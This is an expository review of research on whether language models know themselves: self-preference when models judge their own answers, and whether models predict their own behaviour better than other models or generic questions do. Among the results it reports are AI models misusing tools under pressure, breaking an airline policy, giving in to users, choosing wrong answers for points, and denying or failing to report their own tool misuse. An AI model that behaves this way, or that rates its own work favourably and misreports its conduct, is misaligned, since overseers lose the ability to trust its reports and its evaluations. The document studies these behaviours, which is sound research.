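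The results for identical wrong answers are better evidence of a real preference. When the wrong answers differ, a judge may vote for its own because it still rates that answer as correct, like the student who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54. A substitute that gives 58 doesn't benefit from that mistake, so the judge can appear to favour itself even if authorship has no effect on its vote. This can't explain a preference when both answers are 54. The large judges still preferred their own versions by 8 to 13 points, so something about how they explained the answer must have influenced their votes.

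That could be the quality of the explanation or its length. The published checks don't match substitutes on length, which can have a large effect. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, after accounting for the judge and the model that wrote the answer.

### When the substitute resembles the judge

A judge can falsely appear to prefer its own answer if the replacement differs in plausibility, but matching the two too closely can hide a real preference. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour familiar text, using perplexity as the measure of familiarity. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict each successive word, and models tend to have lower perplexity on their own text. Most of the judges they tested were more likely than people to choose the answer with lower perplexity. When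 perplexity was equal, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference.

Suppose a judge gives unfamiliar wrong answers an average vote of 0.31, and adds 0.10 for its own style and 0.08 for the very similar style of a related model. Its own wrong answers then average 0.41 and the related model's average 0.39, as in the earlier example, which leaves an excess of 0.02. That may be the right figure if self-preference means a response to authorship. But the judge's tastes give its own model an advantage of 0.10 over an unfamiliar competitor, and using the related model as the substitute removes 0.08 of that from the measurement.

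Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by excluding substitutes from the judge's own family. The overall results barely changed, but an average over all judges could hide changes for individual ones, and models from different developers can also write alike. Matching substitutes on how predictable they are to the judge would be a more direct control. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does something similar for family preference. It records the likelihood each judge assigns to an answer and checks how much of the preference remains after accounting for that likelihood.

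### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

Ansari and colleagues avoid the problem of matching two wrong answers by having different judges rank the same answer. On average, the eight models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and every model favoured its own answer. This average is an eight-model version of the home advantage $h$, so differences in answer quality cancel out. Judges also can't rate every answer highly, because they have to rank them.

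Unequal judging skill can still affect the figures for individual judges. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own 4.5th out of eight on average. If the other judges correctly ranked its answers near the bottom, it would appear to favour itself. This could account for some of the preference that the two Qwen models, which wrote the weakest answers, showed for their own. Opus 5, which wrote the strongest answers, may be better than the others at recognising that its answers are the best.

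Neither explanation works well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the largest preference, at 2.94 places. Its figures imply that the other judges ranked its answers between fourth and fifth on average, while it ranked them between first and second. Random voting would have left its answers near the middle. It seems more likely that Sol prefers the kind of answer it writes than that it noticed merits the other seven judges missed, but the researchers can't rule out the second possibility yet because their doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers.

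*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also separates each judge's strictness from the quality of each model's responses. It found that judges were modestly more lenient towards responses from models in their own family.

When Ansari and colleagues revealed who wrote each answer, the judges' average preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. The judges therefore didn't need names to favour their own answers. However, a judge can recognise its own answer from the label "GPT-5.6 Sol" only if it can identify itself as GPT-5.6 Sol.

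### Changing only the stated author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, told each judge whether it had produced what it was rating. To remove differences in writing style, they had models select story elements instead of writing stories. Ten models each chose 20 elements from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

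In the blind experiment, every model rated all 300 selections on four 7-point scales, such as originality and coherence. Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of judging one's own selection after accounting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections.

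This effect was 0.18 points for all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On each scale, those two models gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings. Judges that use so few scores can appear to prefer their own selections, because they rate their own weak selections about as highly as other models' strong ones.

The average effect was also not significant when the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. But the estimated effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the scale, so some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

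For the second experiment, the researchers chose 40 pairs of selections per judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had given them similar scores in the blind experiment. The judge then rated each selection separately, once with the label "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to another language model. Half of the labels were false. The average scores were:

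| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Actually the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Actually another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind ratings, six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

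The true author made almost no difference, but this isn't evidence against self-preference, because Chae and colleagues had chosen pairs to which the judge gave similar scores. If a judge had added half a point to its own selections in the blind experiment, its own selection in each pair would have been half a point worse than the other, and the comparison would not have shown the bias. The researchers use the result only to check that the matching worked. The effect of the label doesn't depend on this matching, because each selection appears with both labels.

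The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, along with scores for novelty and excitement. But it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points, so the label doesn't simply make judges more generous.

These results don't show that models recognise their own work, because the judges were responding to information in the prompt. But they matter for any test that compares self-assessment with an outside judge. The P(True) prompt uses "proposed answer" for every answer, whoever wrote it. If a test instead asks a model about "your answer" and an outside judge about "another model's answer", the wording alone could create or hide an advantage for self-assessment.

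## Asking about the model itself and about AI systems in general

The wording of a question can also serve as a control. If a model predicts its own accuracy no better when asked about itself than when asked about "capable AI agents in general", its predictions probably don't draw on anything it knows specifically about itself. Most tests of this kind measure how well a model predicts behaviour, such as whether it gives in when a user disagrees with it. Behaviour should be easier to predict than correctness, because the model needs to know only what it would say, not whether it would be true.

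### Predicting the second letter of a reply

*Looking Inward* set the pattern for these tests in 2024. The researchers gave a model a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and recorded its reply. In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its reply would be if it received that prompt. In other questions, they asked whether the reply would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

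Before training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same kind of examples about the first, and tested both on datasets that neither had seen in training:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
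| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The home advantage $h$ is about 15 percentage points, while in the trained comparisons of correctness prediction it was at most 0.013 in AUROC. Although the scales differ, the first effect is larger. More data didn't help GPT-4o much, since its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about what GPT-4o would say. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If the model had only memorised its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old reply more often than the new one.

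The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself by starting to work out its reply internally, then reading off the second letter. If GPT-4o does this when predicting Llama, it gets its own reply instead of Llama's. Self-simulation would also explain why models couldn't predict properties of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

The self-prediction advantage didn't extend to every short reply. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge like "Are you sure?", Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate. GPT-3.5's advantage on the main tasks was only 0.8 points. The conference version of *Looking Inward* notes that another model's failure to predict a model's behavior doesn't prove that the training data lacked the information.

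Self-simulation would be less useful for judging correctness, since predicting the answer "B" doesn't reveal whether B is right. It would help if the model could also predict how its probability is spread over the options, because a model that splits its probability between B and C is more likely to be wrong. There is some evidence that trained models can do this. On lists of animals, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 points for untrained models, 8.7 after training on their own behaviour and 21.3 after training on another model's. For Llama, the effect was weaker on other questions.

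### Comparing a model with its close relatives

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data, their developers and much else. An outside model more like the target might predict it better, even without access to its internal states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore tested whether a model predicts itself better than similarity alone would explain.

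They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and gave them no extra training. For a pair of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to the text:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured its preference between the two possible answers, averaged over both orders. If a model can look up its own probabilities, its stated preferences should follow them more closely than they follow another model's.

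The most similar of the other models were versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in their random starting point, followed by base and instruction-trained versions of the same model, other models in the same family, and unrelated models. Song and colleagues also measured similarity as the correlation between two models' direct preferences. They then fitted a regression to test whether a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities better than this similarity predicted.

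They found no such effect. On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, no correlation between stated and direct preferences exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's stated preferences matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as its own. After the adjustment for similarity, the match with the model's own probabilities was slightly worse than expected. Results were similar when models chose the next word in a text, including in nonsense texts, where no right answer would lead all the models to the same choice.

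The comparison with near twins is a much tighter control than anything in *Looking Inward*, although only one family had them. However, the questions were about English, not about the model. A model asked which sentence is better should follow the rules of grammar, even if its own probabilities favour the other sentence. The result shows that these judgments aren't readouts of the model's probabilities, but it doesn't show what the model would report if asked about those probabilities. P(True) has the same limitation, since its questions are also about the world.

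*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a more positive result from asking about a model's internals. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. In the main task, the explaining model received a direction in Llama's activations and had to describe the text that activates it, for example "city names". The reference descriptions came from existing interpretability tools.

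The first score below rates how well each description matches the reference on directions held back from training. The second is for ordinary activations, which the explaining models had not seen in training, and measures how well the description predicts where in a text the direction is active. Both are out of 100:

| Explaining model | Match with reference | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
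| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the nearest training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access explains part of the models' success. They found the same pattern in two other tasks, where models predicted how altering an activation or deleting part of the input would change the output. Llama-3.1-8B explained itself clearly better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained it. But Llama-3-8B, a separate model from the same family, explained Llama-3.1-8B equally well.

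Two of the outside models, Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, were also at a disadvantage because they needed an extra layer to translate the activations into their own format. When the researchers trained this layer in advance to align the two models' activations, the larger Llama's score on ordinary activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Without that step, it did far worse than copying the nearest training example. So part of the gap reflects how easily a model can read the input, and the rest may reflect similarity between models that represent text in similar ways. An advantage from similarity is still useful for interpretability, but it doesn't depend on information that only the model itself has.

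### Removing the self from the question

*Strangers to Themselves* uses more recent models and covers a wider range of behaviour. The researchers tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested the last three both with and without reasoning, so the nine models make twelve entries. None of the models had special training for the main experiments.

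Each of the nine evaluations has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a right answer under pressure. The model predicts its rate in each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Like AUROC, a correlation doesn't depend on the average level of the predictions, so it doesn't measure calibration.

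When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost useless, with an average correlation of +0.04. In the strongest version, they saw the actual test questions one at a time and predicted their own result on each, and the researchers averaged these predictions for each condition. They compared the result with three controls:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
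|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general worked as well as asking it about itself, with a difference of −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03). The frontier models showed no clear benefit from being asked about themselves. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.35 when asked about itself and 0.31 when asked about AI agents in general, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.35 and 0.46.

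The third row looks worse for self-knowledge than it is, because it averages the predictions of about ten models. Averaging cancels out some of their individual errors. If $k$ predictors each have a correlation of $r$ with the target and $\rho$ with one another, their average has a correlation of

$$r_{\text{average}}=r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With ten predictors and a $\rho$ of 0.35, a correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.62. A fairer comparison is to correlate one model's predictions with its own behaviour and then with that of every other model. These correlations averaged +0.27 and +0.25, so a model's predictions matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models'.

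The generic question has a different weakness. Even when the wording doesn't refer to the model itself, the model may try to solve the exam question, and its prediction about "AI agents in general" may then depend on how hard it found the question. In a preliminary run, the researchers asked models to predict a named model's exam results, and the predictions matched the answering model's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21).

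So a tie between the two questions doesn't rule out privileged information. But it shows that the word "you" adds no useful information, which is enough to reject the idea that the model uses a stored record of its own behaviour only when asked about itself. The researchers also rewrote the instructions in the third person, in case "you" elsewhere in the prompt was causing the model to simulate itself. The two questions still tied, at 0.37 for the model itself and 0.38 for AI assistants in general.

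### Predicting accuracy by subject

One evaluation, called Capability, tests self-assessment directly. The models answered 20 questions in each of 57 MMLU subjects, and the final test used 23 of those subjects. A model's actual accuracy had a correlation of +0.43 with its predictions about itself, +0.40 with its predictions about AI agents in general, +0.62 with the average of other models' predictions about themselves, and +0.83 with other models' measured accuracy.

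The last figure is high because models tend to do badly in the same subjects. We can therefore mostly predict a model's weak subjects from other models' results, which leaves little for self-knowledge to explain.

To estimate how much, the researchers first calculated a noise ceiling. Suppose a model would get 80% of all possible questions in a subject right. On a sample of 20, it could easily score 70% or 90% by chance, so even a predictor that knew every true rate wouldn't match the measured rates perfectly. The ceiling $c$ is the correlation such a predictor would reach. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation with other models' average behaviour, then the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is

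$$\text{specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

On Capability, this share is about 0.04. Together with the average $r_{\text{pool}}$ of 0.83, it implies a ceiling of about 0.85. By this estimate, perfect knowledge of the model's own strengths and weaknesses would raise the correlation by only 0.02 for someone who already knew the other models' results. With 23 subjects per model, an improvement that small would be very hard to detect, so a null result here is weak evidence that self-knowledge is absent.

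The 4% figure may be too low for this test. The noise calculation treats the 20 questions as a random sample, but every model answered the same 20 and saw them when making its predictions. If the set happens to be hard, the other models' results reflect that too. At the other extreme, if each model would always give the same answers to those questions, the measured accuracy contains no noise, the ceiling is 1 and the specific share is 1 − 0.83², or 31%. The right figure is probably between 4% and 31%. The researchers use the shares to rank the evaluations, not as exact estimates.

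The models fell well short even in judging which questions are hard for AI systems in general. A model that judged this well could have scored near 0.83 without any self-knowledge.

In the preliminary data, each model's predictions for this evaluation fit that model better than they fit other models, by 0.17. Before running the final test, the researchers predicted in writing that this advantage would reappear, but it fell to 0.03. They report this and the two other failures among their 13 advance predictions.

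The wording did affect how high the predictions were. When models could see the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points and that of AI agents in general by 5. For harmful behaviour, however, predictions about the model itself were 9 points lower than those about AI agents in general. Asking about "you" can therefore change calibration without improving the model's ability to predict where it will do well or badly.

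### Behaviours that vary more between models

If models differ more in a behaviour, there is more for self-knowledge to explain. The table shows the evaluations for which the researchers give a specific share. The last four columns are correlations:

| Evaluation | Specific share | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general | Others' answers | Others' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by subject | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
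| Choosing wrong answers for points | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Handing a customer to a human | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Demographic bias in decisions | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |

The two airline evaluations (handing over a customer and breaking the policy) give only weak evidence of self-knowledge. In both, asking about the model itself beat the generic question by 0.20. But each has only seven conditions, so a single correlation has a sampling error of about 0.4, and averaging over models removes only part of it. Other models' answers about themselves also did about as well or better. The models saw only the start of a long interaction, and even a model with good self-knowledge might fail to predict how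 a customer would respond.

On tool misuse, every model answered the abstract question by predicting that it would never misuse a tool, and a constant prediction gets a correlation of zero. Even when models could see the test items, asking about AI systems in general predicted misuse much better than asking about the model itself. A model might have useful information about its own behaviour and not report it, so this result doesn't show whether the models were unaware of their misuse or denied it. Models have no obvious reason to deny anything about their accuracy, but accuracy showed little model-specific variation.

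The test of demographic bias avoids most of these problems. The models made yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and parole, then predicted how their approval rate for one group would differ from their rate for 40-year-old white men. The specific share is large, each decision takes a single reply, and the test needs no answer key. Asking about "you" also didn't shift the average prediction. The two questions tied at +0.26.

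There was still a small sign of something model-specific. After the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could explain, self-predictions correlated with the model's own bias at +0.15 (95% interval +0.05 to +0.26). The result for sycophancy was similar, at +0.21, though the researchers hadn't planned that test in advance. These correlations can't establish self-knowledge, because a model may infer, from a careful reading of the questions, something about AI behaviour in general that the average of the other models misses. But they are a reason not to treat the tie as proof that the models have no self-knowledge.

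The models also showed no self-specific advantage when they read records of past behaviour. Each of the six smaller models received the measured history of every model in that group, including its own, and predicted the remaining results. The average correlation was +0.24 for a model's own history and +0.25 for another's. This comparison keeps the reader the same and changes only the history, so differences in reading ability between models don't affect it.

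### Why the studies disagree

The positive and negative results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. *Looking Inward* and the study of Llama's internals both trained models on the task, while Song and colleagues and the main experiments in *Strangers to Themselves* didn't. Before training, the models in *Looking Inward* could barely predict their own behavior either.

*Strangers to Themselves* trained four models to predict properties of their own replies, as in the earlier study, to test whether this would close the gap. On new categories of question, Llama-3.3-70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% and Qwen3-30B from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the average correlation for their abstract predictions about behaviour barely changed for Llama (0.18 to 0.19) and rose only slightly for Qwen (0.13 to 0.20). This is good evidence that the two abilities are separate. The study doesn't retest the home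 advantage, however, because no second model learned from the same records.

Training on behaviour rates had narrower benefits, and it also changed the behaviour, which complicates the results. After training, Gemma-4-31B's correlation on demographic bias rose from 0.00 to 0.41. But the prediction from other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. The remaining gain of 0.29 is a better estimate of what Gemma learned about itself, though another model with the same training might have learned as much about Gemma.

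The researchers offer a possible explanation for the difference between tasks and label it interpretation. When a model predicts the second letter of a short reply, the information it needs may already be in its activations as it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report it. A tendency to give in to users across hundreds of conversations isn't present in any single calculation, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact.

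Correctness falls between the two. It concerns one question at a time, so the model could have information about how certain it is when it reads the question. But training alone doesn't seem to give the model a large advantage in predicting its own correctness, because outside models with the same training predicted it almost as well. Self-probes did slightly better on factual questions, which suggests that some model-specific information exists, at least before the model puts it into words.

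The choice of outside model matters as much as training. In both studies that included closely related models, those models did about as well as the model itself. *Looking Inward* didn't include any, so we don't know how much of its 15-point advantage would remain if it had. Nearly identical models would be a good test here too, but only on prompts where their replies differ, because otherwise each could predict the other by simulating itself.
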